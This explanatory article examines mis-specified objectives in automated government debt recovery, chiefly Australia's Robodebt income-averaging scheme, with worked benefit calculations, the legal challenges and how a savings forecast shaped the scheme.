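# Mis-specified objectives in automated government debt recovery and benefit enforcement

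## How governments recover overpayments, and what a mis-specified objective is

Automated debt recovery is the use of computer systems to find people who may have received too much in benefits, or paid too little tax, and to demand the money. Governments have compared benefit and tax records for decades, but officials used to work out what a difference between the records meant. More recently, several governments have used software to make that judgement or dropped it altogether. The best-known example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that began in 2015 and raised debts from averaged annual income until November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in 2023 that the averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. Agencies in the United States, the Netherlands, Denmark, the United Kingdom and France have had related problems, some with quite different technology.

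Debt recovery and benefit enforcement are meant to ensure that each person is paid what the law allows. That is hard to observe directly, so agencies and ministers track easier measures, such as the number of debts raised or the savings recorded. A system's objective is mis-specified if the system can score well on such measures while charging people money they do not owe.

### How a benefit depends on income

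The amount of a means-tested benefit depends on the recipient's income or assets. JobSeeker Payment, Australia's unemployment benefit, is a typical example. Services Australia, which pays benefits under the name Centrelink, assesses income each fortnight, so the fortnight is the assessment period. For a single person without children, the first $150 of income does not reduce the payment. This amount is called the income-free area. The payment then falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income between $150 and $256, and by 60 cents for each dollar above $256. This rate of reduction is called the taper. The payment reaches zero at an income of $1,557.17, which implies a full payment of about $834.

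The assessment period matters as much as the rates. Suppose someone earns $3,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next. She is entitled to nothing for the first and to $834 for the second. Now split the same $3,000 evenly. Each fortnight shows $1,500 of income and an entitlement of about $34, or $69 for the two, and some $765 of correctly paid benefit looks like an overpayment. The error can also run the other way. With earnings of $1,200 and then nothing, an even split would raise the total entitlement by about $101, because it applies the income-free area and the lower taper twice. (These sums ignore working credits, which let people keep more of their payment when their income rises.)

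Australia had trouble with assessment periods well before Robodebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that officials had unlawfully spread people's income across two or more payment periods since at least 2003. The practice stopped in December 2020. Early estimates were that it affected about 100,000 debts. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson (2025), reported in *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No.2) Bill 2025* that better sampling had raised the estimate to about 5.5 million potentially affected debts, belonging to 3 million people. In most of the sampled cases, the person would still owe a debt after a lawful calculation, but only 37% would keep the same amount.

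### From payment to collection

A shop worker who claims benefit between jobs might report her earnings each fortnight. The benefits department checks them by data matching, which means comparing two sets of records about the same people. According to Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter from a committee's inquiry into Robodebt, the department sends her identity details to the tax office, which looks for a high-confidence match and returns the income her employers reported. Software then compares this with what she declared. The weak point in Australia was that employers had to report only an annual figure to the tax office, without the dates of employment.

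If the two figures differed, a caseworker used to investigate the discrepancy. The caseworker wrote to the recipient and telephoned her to ask for evidence such as payslips. If she could not supply enough, the caseworker could ask her employer for dated pay records. The caseworker then worked out by hand whether the recipient owed anything. In 2009–10, about 25.5% of discrepancies ended at this stage because the recipient or the employer showed that the payment had been correct.

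This was slow. In an email of November 2014, which appears in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an official wrote that 260,000 recipients had matches for a single financial year and that there were enough staff to review about 30,000 of them, the ones at highest risk. The official proposed calculating the other debts automatically, without asking employers. By late 2016 the department had made recipients do the checking. Letters directed them to a website, where they could confirm the annual figure or prove their fortnightly earnings, in some cases back to 2010. If they did not reply, the department used the tax data alone. Lawyers call this a reversed burden of proof, because the person has to disprove a debt that the agency has not proved. The committee at the Parliament of Australia pointed out that individuals also lack the department's legal powers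 to obtain old payroll records. The department went from about 20,000 interventions a year to between 10,000 and 20,000 a week.

The shop worker then receives a debt notice. She can ask the department to review its decision, and can then go to a tribunal and the Federal Court. In principle she can seek a review at any stage, but many people first learned of the discrepancy from the debt notice. In 2017 the department could withhold up to 15% of a current recipient's payments. With former recipients, it first tried to agree on a repayment plan. If that failed, it could take a tax refund, add interest, use private collectors, take money from wages and bank accounts, sue, or stop the person from leaving the country.

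Officials have limited freedom to let a debt go. Under the policy in *Debt recovery*, from Australia's Department of Social Services, agencies must pursue a debt unless an Act authorises them to write it off, they cannot legally recover it, or recovery would cost too much. That rule is sensible for real debts, but some debts are doubtful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia hold off recovery while a person disputes the debt, subject to any express legal authority.

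### Discrepancy, overpayment, debt and fraud

Public debate about benefits tends to treat these four words as interchangeable. A discrepancy is only a difference between two records. Someone may have hidden earnings, but there are more ordinary explanations. Some recipients had given their employer's trading name while the tax record used the company name, so the software counted the same wage twice. Other discrepancies came from items that the income test excludes, such as laundry and uniform allowances.

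In *Social Security Overpayments and Debt Recovery*, the lawyer Peter Sutherland (2017) defines an overpayment as a payment higher than the legislation authorises. This includes overpayments caused by agency mistakes and accidents of timing, as well as by the recipient's errors or deception.

Not every overpayment becomes a debt. In Australian law, a social security debt exists only where legislation creates one, as DSS's *Debts due to the Commonwealth* states. Under Services Australia's staff instructions, some excess payments create no debt because of the notification rules, but others are recoverable even when the agency's own error caused them. Agencies also use "debt" more loosely for any sum they tell a person to repay, so a "debt" may be more than the person owes, or the person may owe nothing. Cancelling a debt does not show whether the person owed it. According to The Nightly's *Government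 wipes 1.2 million Centrelink debts as waiver threshold raised*, the minister, Tanya Plibersek, defended that waiver by saying that chasing small sums wasted money and caused needless stress, reasons that apply whether or not people owed the money.

Fraud is a criminal offence and requires conduct that is false, misleading or reckless. According to Sutherland's figures, the Department of Human Services (now Services Australia) raised 2.44 million debts in 2015–16 and referred 980 cases to prosecutors, or roughly one for every 2,500 debts. Referrals give only a lower bound on fraud.

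Official statistics can count cases as fraud that a court would not. *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), estimates that overpayments due to fraud were worth 2.2% of the department's spending, compared with 0.6% for claimants' errors and 0.4% for official error. A suspicion of fraudulent intent is enough for an overpayment to be counted as fraud in these estimates. DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) explains that reviewers also assume fraud when a claimant does not send requested evidence and the claim ends. The department now withdraws that assumption if the person claims again and produces the evidence. This change alone cut the previous year's estimate of fraud in Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, by £130 million.

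### False positives and base rates

A false positive is a person whom a check flags although she owes nothing. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct. It depends on the quality of the check, but also on the base rate, meaning how common overpayment is in the group under examination. DWP estimates that 21 in 100 Universal Credit claims are overpaid, and 2 in 100 State Pension claims. Imagine a check that catches 80% of overpaid claims and wrongly flags 20% of the others, and apply it to 1,000 claims of each kind:

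| | Universal Credit | State Pension |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid claims | 210 | 20 |
| Other claims | 790 | 980 |
| Overpaid claims that the check flags | 168 | 16 |
| False positives | 158 | 196 |
| Precision | 52% | 8% |

The check is the same in both columns, yet among pensioners more than nine in ten flags are false. If a caseworker looks into each flag, a false positive leads to a letter and perhaps some phone calls. Without a caseworker, it can become a debt. The Australian proposal of 2014 risked both producing many false flags and turning them into debts. It was promoted as a way to reach people outside the high-risk pool, who were less likely to owe anything if the department's risk ranking worked at all.

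Nobody can calculate precision without knowing which flagged people really owed money, and this was the central issue in a 2017 argument over Robodebt. Critics said that 20% of its initial letters were wrong, because that share of recipients turned out to owe nothing. The department replied that the letters only asked for an explanation, and that the system was working as designed because 80% led to a debt and the other 20% of people explained the difference. That is a defensible account of the letters. But the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, correctly objected that no one knew how many of the 80% owed the sums demanded. A recipient who never answered could receive a debt by default, so the 80% figure doesn't show how often the debts were right.

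The older figure gives some reason for suspicion. In 2009–10, caseworkers cleared about 25.5% of discrepancies. If they too had concentrated on the riskiest cases, checking a wider range of cases later should have brought in more innocent discrepancies and raised the share cleared, but the share fell. This is only weak evidence, because the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways.

### Objectives, proxies and three faults

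An objective is what a system or agency works to achieve, judging by what it counts and rewards, and it may differ from the mission statement. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of one that matters but is hard to measure. An objective is mis-specified when an agency can meet it without achieving the purpose behind it.

Agencies need proxies, and some are fairly good. For its 2026 estimates, for example, DWP had specialist staff review 13,043 randomly selected claims, about 0.05% of those in payment, for both underpayments and overpayments. Even this measure is one-sided, because the headline figures include overpayments caused by claimants' own mistakes, while the corresponding underpayments have been published separately since 2024.

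Australia's compliance figures were much further from the purpose. In the department's table for 2015–16, which Sutherland reproduces, the number of debts raised through compliance work rose 66.5% to 210,009, and their value rose 91.8% to $694.6 million. Other rows give interventions, reductions in payments and savings. The table has no row for people the department had paid too little, or for debts it withdrew as wrong, so a false debt counts as a success.

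Even the savings were disputed. Sutherland cites a newspaper story that said the national Audit Office had found compliance efforts $270 million short of a $790 million target, while the department claimed savings of $998 million and a surplus of $210 million. The minister attributed the difference to accounting methods. Neither total measures how many people received the right amount.

An automated debt recovery or benefit enforcement system can have the wrong aim, the wrong measure or unfit data, and asking what would still be wrong if its records were perfect helps to tell these faults apart. If ministers want benefit spending to fall whether or not recipients are entitled to the money, the aim is wrong, and perfect records would only help them pursue it more efficiently. If an agency wants correct payments but counts the debts it raises, the measure is wrong. Better records would reduce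 the errors, but staff would still have no reason to look for underpayments, since finding one adds nothing to the count. An agency can also have the right measure but compute it from unfit data. Australian law sets entitlement by the fortnight, for example, but an annual income total does not show when the person earned the money. Perfect records would solve this problem, and so would a caseworker who phones the employer, though more slowly. A single scheme can have all three faults, so a debate about data quality may leave a bad aim unaddressed.

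An agency can mis-specify an objective without using machine learning. Some agencies do use statistical models, and part of the objective is then the target variable, the outcome that developers train the model to predict. Robodebt needed little more than division and subtraction. Part of its objective came from the program's rules, which based the calculation on annual income when a person didn't answer a letter. Another part came from a forecast of savings. In November 2014, months before the government approved the scheme, senior manager Mark Withnell wrote that savings over four years "will likely approach $1b", according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Once a figure like that enters a budget, officials have a sum to deliver before anyone knows what people owe. A staff target can have the same effect on a smaller scale. If managers count closed files, a caseworker can close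 files faster by not ringing employers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

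## Robodebt: how averaging annual income created debts

The errors in Robodebt came mainly from income averaging. The Department of Human Services took the income that an employer had reported to the tax office for a year, divided it equally among the fortnights, and treated each share as what the person had earned in that fortnight. Services Australia lists four official names for successive versions of the scheme: PAYG Manual Intervention Process, Online Compliance Intervention, Employment Income Confirmation, and Check and Update Past Income. ("PAYG" means "pay as you go", Australia's system for taxing wages at source.) The letters and web pages changed between versions, but the department continued to average income.

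### From tax record to debt notice

Data matching with the tax office flagged roughly 300,000 likely overpayments a year, according to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). The tax record gave a period of employment as well as annual income, but an employer could enter the whole financial year as that period. If a student worked two weeks in each holiday, the employer might report one unbroken period from the first day of work to the last.

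In the fully automated version, which started in September 2016, the software then sent a letter to the person's account on the government website myGov or to her last known address. She had 21 days to go online and "confirm" her income, and got a reminder if she had not done so within 14 days. Until 20 January 2017, the letter did not include a telephone number. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), staff left the number out so that people would have to respond online.

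Many people did not realise that they could also correct the tax figures on the website or enter their pay for each period. A casual security guard, whom Glenn calls Mr S, complained to the Ombudsman. He said he had claimed benefit only when he had no work. He confirmed the annual total because it was right, and received a debt of $3,777.43. The department reduced the debt to zero after he updated his employment details. By confirming the annual total, people like him had in effect agreed to averaging, but the website did not clearly explain that their income would be averaged or that the result could be wrong.

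The software also averaged a person's annual income if she did not reply by the deadline. If she entered her pay for only some fortnights, it spread the rest of the annual figure over the others. If her figures fell outside preset tolerances and she could not verify them, the department used the tax data instead. The only fortnights exempt from averaging were those for which the department had already verified her income, for example from payslips.

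For each remaining fortnight on benefit, the software applied the income test to the averaged amount and compared the result with what the department had paid. The sum of the differences became the debt. The notice did not explain the calculation.

The department also added a 10% penalty, which it called a recovery fee. Under the Social Security Act, this fee applies when a person has, without a reasonable excuse, refused or failed to give information about income, or knowingly or recklessly given false information. The first version of the software asked recipients whether personal factors had affected their ability to declare their income correctly, and added the fee unless they said yes. People who believed their declarations were correct would naturally say no, especially as the question came before they knew of any debt. People who never got the letter could not answer, so they were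 charged the fee too. In many of these cases, the department's only sign of misreporting was the average. After the Ombudsman's office raised concerns in early 2017, the department stopped adding the fee automatically for people who responded.

The department then collected the debts through its usual channels. In February 2017 it began sending the first letters by registered post, allowing 28 days from receipt to reply, and accepting bank statements from people without payslips. These changes must have helped some recipients, but the department still averaged annual income when it had no answer it would accept.

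### Five differences from the manual process

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found five significant differences between Robodebt and how the department had previously handled the same tax data.

| | Manual process | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's annual figure | A reason to investigate | Enough to raise a debt, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it |
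| Finding the facts | An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and could require records from employers | The recipient had to disprove the figure or face a debt and a penalty |
| Averaging | Officers used it in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that it matched her real income | The software used it whenever the department had accepted no other information |
| Staff | An officer handled each review | Most cases were meant to run online from start to finish |
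| Years covered | Officers reviewed one year's matches at a time | The department went back about five years |

The commission considered the first of these the major one. The last made the second much harder on people, because they had to account for pay from years earlier, though the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The rationale for going back so far was also weak. Officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most suspicious files for each year and had probably found most of the money, but officials seem to have assumed that old discrepancies meant uncollected debts.

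The department had used averaging since the early 1980s, as it told the Ombudsman's office in defence of the practice, but under its guidelines staff could average only after they had tried "every possible means of obtaining the actual income information". Robodebt applied the method to people who had worked for part of the year and were entitled to the full rate for the rest, although the department had warned in the same guidelines that averaging over 12 months would give a wrong result for them.

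### A worked example

Consider a woman who earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a financial year and then loses her job. She earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights. She claims benefit only after losing the job, truthfully declares no income, and receives the full payment, which in this example is $527.60 a fortnight. The income test has the same form as today's, with lower thresholds. The first $104 of income has no effect, the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar between $104 and $254, and it falls by 60 cents for each dollar above $254. (As before, the sums leave out working credits.)

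Her employer reports $26,000 and gives the whole year as the period of employment. Centrelink's records show earnings of zero. There is a discrepancy of $26,000, although both records are correct as far as they go and she has been paid exactly what she was due. If she does not reply, or confirms the annual figure, the calculation runs as follows:

- Averaged income: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
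- Reduction at 50 cents in the dollar: 0.5 × ($254 − $104) = $75.00
- Reduction at 60 cents in the dollar: 0.6 × ($1,000 − $254) = $447.60
- Total reduction: $75.00 + $447.60 = $522.60 a fortnight
- Supposed entitlement: $527.60 − $522.60 = $5.00 a fortnight
- Debt for 13 fortnights on benefit: 13 × $522.60 = $6,793.80

The 10% penalty adds $679.38, bringing the demand to $7,473.18. That is more than the $6,858.80 in benefit the department paid her over the half-year.

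With accurate employment dates, the software would have spread the $26,000 over the first 13 fortnights, when she was not on benefit, and found no debt. Something similar happened to a complainant whom Glenn calls Ms H. She left a job in November 2010 and moved. When she claimed benefit, she told Centrelink that she had stopped working there, but the employer's record covered the whole of 2010–11. Averaging contributed to a debt of $5,874.53, and a collection agency demanded immediate payment. Ms H asked whether Centrelink could contact the business, which had changed hands several times, and staff told her that this was her responsibility. The department eventually reduced the debt to zero.

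### Why the average gives a different answer

If E(*y*) is the payment due in a fortnight with income *y*, the correct total over *n* fortnights is E(*y*₁) + E(*y*₂) + … + E(*y*ₙ). Averaging replaces this with *n* × E(*ȳ*), where *ȳ* is the mean income. The two totals are always equal if E is a straight line over the incomes in question, but the benefit formula has bends. With the rates above, E is flat up to an income of $104, then slopes down, slopes down slightly more steeply after $254, and is zero from $1,008.33 upward.

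The last bend, at $1,008.33, makes averaging too harsh. Once a person's income in a fortnight passes that point, she has no more benefit to lose in that fortnight, but averaging counts the excess against her in leaner fortnights. The bends at $104 and $254 have the opposite effect, because spreading income evenly applies the income-free area and the lower taper in every fortnight. Both effects are instances of Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a curve's values is at least as high as its value at the average where the curve bends upward, and no higher where it bends downward.

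Averaging also moved income between time on benefit and time off it, and this would have caused errors even with a perfectly straight formula. In the worked example, half of the woman's wages moved into the months when she had no job. For someone who earned money only while on benefit, the same step moves income out of the benefit period and makes the debt too small. The four people below all declared no income to Centrelink, but only the first was right to do so:

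| Benefit and earnings over 26 fortnights | Correct debt | Debt after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| On benefit for 13 fortnights with no earnings; earned $2,000 in each of the other 13 | $0 | $6,793.80 |
| On benefit throughout; earned $400 every fortnight | $4,227.60 | $4,227.60 |
| On benefit throughout; earned $500 every second fortnight | $2,893.80 | $1,898.00 |
| On benefit for 13 fortnights and earned $800 in each; no earnings in the other 13 | $5,233.80 | $2,113.80 |

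Averaging gets the second case right because the income really was the same in every fortnight. In the last case it loses 60% of the debt. So the method was a poor one even for a government that cared only about recovering money. Nor do the errors cancel out in any way that matters to the people concerned, since a lenient result for one person does nothing for another who is paying back money she did not owe. (Income spreading also led to false findings in Michigan's unemployment insurance system.)

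Glenn found that averaging had favoured some complainants and overstated the debts of others. He asked the department whether it had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low, and it had not. In six of the complaints he described, recalculation reduced the total debt from $20,597 to $1,717, or about 8% of the original. These cases show how large the errors could be, but they can't be used to estimate the average error, because people whose debts were understated had no reason to complain.

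Glenn nevertheless concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS". That qualification matters because, if the department has only an annual total, an average can follow the program's rules and still be far from what the person earned. Glenn also had unreliable information from the government. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concluded that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to.

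### How often the assumption failed

Averaging would have done less damage if most recipients' earnings had been steady. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, tested whether they were for the Royal Commission, using data from the Department of Social Services. He looked at people who received any of five payments from 2010–11 to 2018–19. These payments covered about 91% of the people the scheme reviewed between 2016 and 2019.

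Very few recipients with earnings had a stable income over a whole financial year. Whiteford reported in an article on Austaxpolicy that the share was below 3% for youth payments, around 5% for Newstart (then the main unemployment benefit) and Austudy (a payment for older students), and 5% to 10% for parenting payments. Among most of those with variable incomes, more than 90% had periods when their income differed from their average by over $100 a fortnight, and more than 80% had differences over $200. On the 60-cent taper, a $200 error in income changes the payment by $120.

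People also moved on and off benefits frequently. Newstart had about 783,000 recipients at the start of 2015–16, but nearly 1.2 million people received it at some point in that year. Anyone who received it for only part of the year could have earned most of their income during the rest. Students were especially likely to be affected, because the Australian academic year starts around the middle of the tax year.

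Official statistics for 2014 already showed that the pay of about 53% of casual workers varied from one pay period to the next. Whiteford told the ANU Reporter that governments had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. The department was therefore assuming steady earnings among people whom government policy had encouraged to take irregular work.

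Whiteford's data rule out the idea that averaging was a reasonable default with only a few exceptions. They do not show what share of Robodebt debts were wrong, or by how much, because they describe recipients in general rather than the people the department selected, and because a variable income can make the averaged debt either too high or too low.

The department had evidence that people would often fall back on the default, which made the choice of default matter more. It ran a pilot in two stages in 2015, with 1,000 people in the first and 1,600 in the second. Glenn reports that 40% of them made contact after the first letter, and that half of that group chose to proceed with the tax data. That leaves about one person in five who might have supplied better information. The pilot produced debts in 69.6% of cases, at an average of $2,546.21, and only about 2% of people appealed. The low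 appeal rate is weak evidence that the debts were sound, because most people had not been in touch at all and a recipient who sees only an annual figure has little basis for disputing the debt.

The automated system gave much the same result as the pilot. By 27 January 2017, according to departmental figures cited by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 99,404 people, or 76% of those subject to the online system, had debts based on averaging. Some had moved house, some had stopped checking their myGov accounts, and others had confirmed the annual figure without knowing the consequences. It was predictable that many people would not reply, because the department was writing to former recipients about payments from up to five years earlier, and their failure to reply was not evidence that they owed money.

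### The Solicitor-General's advice and the Amato case

The government did not change its position until two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish a debt because the applicant's fortnightly income had varied. They also found nothing in the legislation that allowed the department to treat the average as her income. The department chose to recalculate her debt from other evidence, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also began seeking an opinion from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers.

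The Solicitor-General gave that opinion in September 2019. According to the summary by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, averaged tax data could not establish that a debt existed, or how large it was, without further evidence that the person had earned a consistent fortnightly income over periods that precisely matched those the employer had declared. Under these conditions the average equals the actual income, as in the second row of the table above. So in the Solicitor-General's opinion, averaging could be used only where it made no difference to the result. More people might have met this test than Whiteford's figures suggest, since someone can have a steady wage in a three-month job without having a steady income all year. But the department would have needed payslips or employer records to identify them, and with those records it would not have needed to average.

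Deanna Amato, a local government worker who had received Austudy, brought the second case. She had worked full-time for the first half of the 2011–12 tax year and then stopped to study. Centrelink averaged her income over all 26 fortnights and decided that she had misreported her earnings from April to June 2012. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, puts the resulting debt at $2,754 in its *Explainer* (2019). Centrelink sent eight letters to an old address, which she had no duty to update because she was no longer on benefit. She first heard of the debt in January 2019, when she learned that Centrelink had taken her entire tax refund of $1,709.87 (Victoria Legal Aid, *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’*, 2019).

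After she sued, Centrelink used its legal powers to get records from her former employer and her bank. It then decided that it had overpaid her by $1.48. The department could have made the same enquiries before it raised the debt, as its officers would have done under the manual process.

The government had already repaid Amato, but the case went on. On 25 November 2019 the government conceded that averaging her income, adding the penalty and seizing the refund had all been unlawful. Two days later, Justice Davies made orders with both sides' consent, and the government agreed to pay Amato $92 in interest. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes the orders as stating that there was "no probative material" that the average reflected her actual income. The Canberra Times' *irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* quotes the court's conclusion that the decision-maker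 therefore "could not have been satisfied that a debt was owed" in the amount alleged.

Amato's lawyers had also argued that a person's failure to respond cannot make up for a bad calculation. An agency may be entitled to decide without the person's help if she does not respond, but her silence does not show what she earned in a given fortnight. The same reasoning would apply if an officer had calculated the debts manually, so automation did not make them unlawful, although it greatly increased their number.

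Because both sides agreed to the orders, the court never heard full argument on averaging, and the government conceded only Amato's own case. But on 19 November, before the orders, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged tax data, and in 2020 it agreed to refund debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

### Income apportionment

Some problems with how Centrelink assigned income to fortnights remained after averaging ended. The unlawful spreading of income that the Ombudsman traced back to at least 2003 was a separate method, income apportionment, which started with a payslip instead of an annual total. Benefit fortnights and pay periods often start on different days, and a payslip may not show which days a person worked. Staff therefore spread the pay evenly over the period on the payslip, usually between a week and a month, even if that period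 ran across two benefit fortnights.

Anderson (2023), in *Lessons in lawfulness*, gives the example of a casual worker who earns $1,120 in one benefit fortnight and $280 in the next. A single 14-day payslip for $1,400 covers the last week of the first fortnight and the first week of the second. Apportionment assigns $100 to each day, which puts $700 in each fortnight. With the benefit rates from the worked example above, she should receive nothing for the first fortnight and $437 for the second. Under apportionment she receives $185 for each, or $370 in total, so she loses $67. Other patterns of work would produce an overpayment.

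The law allowed staff to spread income across fortnights for people with regular hours and regular pay, but not for people whose income varied. Anderson concluded that the agencies had genuinely misunderstood the legislation, whereas they began and continued Robodebt without legislative changes they knew it needed. Apportionment also usually caused smaller errors in any one fortnight than Robodebt did, but it lasted much longer and affected ordinary payment rates as well as debts. It also raised doubts about criminal cases, because prosecutors may have relied on debt amounts calculated this way. It ended when an unrelated amendment made Centrelink assess income in the fortnight the employer pays it.

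Correcting the old cases has been difficult. In 2023 the agencies' lawyers still disagreed about what evidence staff should use to recalculate the debts. Official instructions provided for recalculating a debt only when someone asked for a review, and they did not cover people who might have been underpaid. Anderson criticised this as inflexible and recommended a policy on when the agencies should reopen cases themselves, which they accepted only in part. Parliament's 2025 legislation, on which he later reported, instead made the old method lawful retrospectively and set up capped payments for people with affected debts. It does not correct the amounts to match what people earned in each fortnight.

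## Robodebt: how the savings target shaped the scheme and kept it running

Officials turned to averaging to deal with a backlog. Each year, data matching produced far more discrepancies than the Department of Human Services could investigate, and in early 2014 its compliance branch began looking for a cheaper method. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, drawing on thousands of emails and drafts, found that staff had chosen averaging before anyone estimated what it would save. But once an estimate was in a ministerial brief, it became a reason to keep averaging when other officials objected.

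Most of the objections came from the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefit policy and legislation. A separate department, Human Services, ran Centrelink.

### A backlog becomes a budget proposal

In April 2014 Jason Ryman, a director in the compliance branch, asked colleagues why they needed "additional verification" before relying on data from a trusted source. He was looking for data with "big bang application". The branch's first outline already contained the rule that later caused so much trouble, under which Human Services would tell people what the tax records showed and use those records if they did nothing.

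Staff knew that some of the debts could be wrong. In July a departmental lawyer raised concerns about their accuracy and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. Ryman wrote that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". According to a colleague's later evidence, the consensus was that internal reviews and appeals would deal with inaccurate debts. But only about 2% of people appealed in the pilot the following year.

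The idea became a budget proposal after 14 October 2014, when officials from the two departments met to discuss measures for the next Budget. A manager recorded that they had considered options for "the large number of matches we create with no capacity to complete". Within ten days, staff had counted 866,857 matches from 2010–11 to 2012–13 that nobody had started to review. Human Services could manage about 30,000 high-risk reviews a year, so the backlog would have taken almost 29 years to clear.

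A shortage of staff says nothing about whether people owe money. Yet officials came to describe the same number in stronger and stronger terms:

| Date | Description of the 866,857 |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | "Uninitiated" matches |
| December 2014 | Customers "at risk of undeclared or under declared income" |
| February 2015 | Customers with "potential incorrect payments" |
| February 2016 | Customers with "likely incorrect payments" |

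The first three descriptions all date from before the pilot, so new evidence about these people cannot explain the change between them.

### The $1.2 billion estimate

In November 2014, staff tested "smoothing", their usual word for averaging, on cases from 2010–11. It produced an overpayment in 94% of them, but these debts were hypothetical and no recipient had a chance to correct them. When caseworkers made enquiries about discrepancies in 2009–10, they cleared 25.5% of them, whereas smoothing cleared only 6% of its cases. The years and the cases differed, but the gap was large enough that someone should have asked whether smoothing was creating debts that people did not owe.

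A December paper on the proposal's assumptions recorded that smoothing increased debts by 13.06%. If that figure came from a comparison with debts calculated from actual fortnightly earnings, Human Services had measured a bias in its method before it asked for money to build the system. The errors in individual cases would have been larger, because in the total, debts that were too small partly offset those that were too large.

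Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014. A week later, he asked Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, for ways to protect the integrity of welfare spending. The December draft of the Robodebt proposal had a row of x's in place of the savings figure. By 9 January, Mark Withnell, the senior manager responsible for the proposal, had a figure for the minister's brief: $1.2 billion in gross savings from 866,857 interventions. He added that this "would more than off-set the cost of all other proposals" in the brief. The proposal was therefore valuable to the department as a source of funds for other proposals, a benefit that had little to do with correct payments.

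The estimate works out at about $1,384 for every match, including those where the person owed nothing. DSS had figures that suggested caution. That same month, it compiled the results of compliance reviews in 2013–14:

| | All compliance reviews, 2013–14 | Proposal of January 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 803,266 | 866,857 |
| Debts raised | 103,779 (13% of reviews) | – |
| Total value | $355.9 million | $1.2 billion |
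| Average debt | $3,429 | – |
| Value per review | $443 | $1,384 |

At $443 each, the proposed reviews would have brought in about $384 million, less than a third of the forecast. This comparison is rough, because the earlier reviews looked at much more than wages, and a mismatch with tax records is probably better evidence than many of the other triggers for a review. But the backlog held cases the department had passed over in favour of riskier ones. An estimate that treated the backlog's discrepancies as money owed, or assumed they would yield as much as the cases caseworkers had picked first, was bound to be too high.

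In January 2015, DSS officials told Human Services that $1.2 billion was at the upper end of possible overpayments and unlikely to be a realistic estimate of what the government could collect. They said the brief should use lower figures. They also warned about false positives, and suggested a minimum threshold and a way to exclude people whose earnings might have come from a period off benefit. Human Services was still using the $1.2 billion figure in February 2016.

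The pilot's results seemed to support the savings forecast, working out at about $1,772 of debt per case, well above the $1,384 needed. But most people in the pilot had never been in touch with the department, so it mainly showed that income averaging could generate enough debts to meet the forecast. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later wrote of the "unreality" of the projected savings.

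### How the legal warning dropped out of the Cabinet papers

DSS policy staff had rejected income averaging in November 2014. An acting director advised that the law required fortnightly assessment, so a debt calculated from averaged income could be incorrect. He added that he could not see how to defend such a debt in a tribunal when Human Services had the power to ask employers for records. On 18 December, a DSS lawyer agreed that these debts might not be consistent with the legislation.

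A DSS branch manager had intended to take the idea "off the table" and tell Human Services once the legal advice arrived, but it arrived just before Christmas and nobody did so. Two DSS officials later told investigators they had found the proposal laughable, or so bad it made them want to swear. They had not told Human Services this, and it had every reason to think DSS was interested.

In the drafts they prepared in January, Human Services officials called the existing method a "current cumbersome process" and listed the need to apply income fortnightly among the "legislative and policy constraints" on their work. But the fortnightly rule determines what a person is entitled to, so an agency that stops applying it can process more cases but no longer knows whether they contain overpayments.

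DSS sent written objections on 20 January 2015, and the two departments discussed them by telephone two days later. Andrew Whitecross, then acting head of social security policy at DSS, said averaging could not establish an overpayment in a particular fortnight without further evidence. At most, it could identify discrepancies for people who had been on benefit throughout the period the tax record covered. He also said small discrepancies were unlikely to reflect misreporting and did not belong in a savings estimate.

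By Whitecross's account, Withnell did not dispute any of this. He replied that Human Services lacked the staff to collect the evidence, and that it would not reach $1.2 billion in savings if it left out small discrepancies and people who had been on benefit for only part of the period. This is the best evidence that the savings figure shaped the scheme, because the people Whitecross wanted to leave out included those most likely to get a false debt, and Human Services needed their debts to reach that figure.

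Within three and a half hours of the start of that call, Withnell sent a colleague a new version of the attachment describing the proposal. He had deleted every reference to income smoothing and the need for new legislation. The same afternoon, a member of Ryman's team drafted a question to the department's own lawyers about whether smoothing was allowed. Ryman told her to hold off, saying "I think we are very safe". The lawyers had advised on other aspects of the plan a week earlier, but nobody had asked them about smoothing.

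After further objections from DSS, Human Services restored part of the warning. The brief that Morrison signed on 20 February included DSS's advice that the proposal would need legislative change but did not mention averaging. Ministers seem to have wanted to avoid legislation. Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services, had asked in her notes of a 2 February meeting what the government could do without it. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, gave evidence that a colleague at Human Services told her in late February that Morrison also wanted to avoid it. Wilson replied that without new legislation the department could not change how it calculated income.

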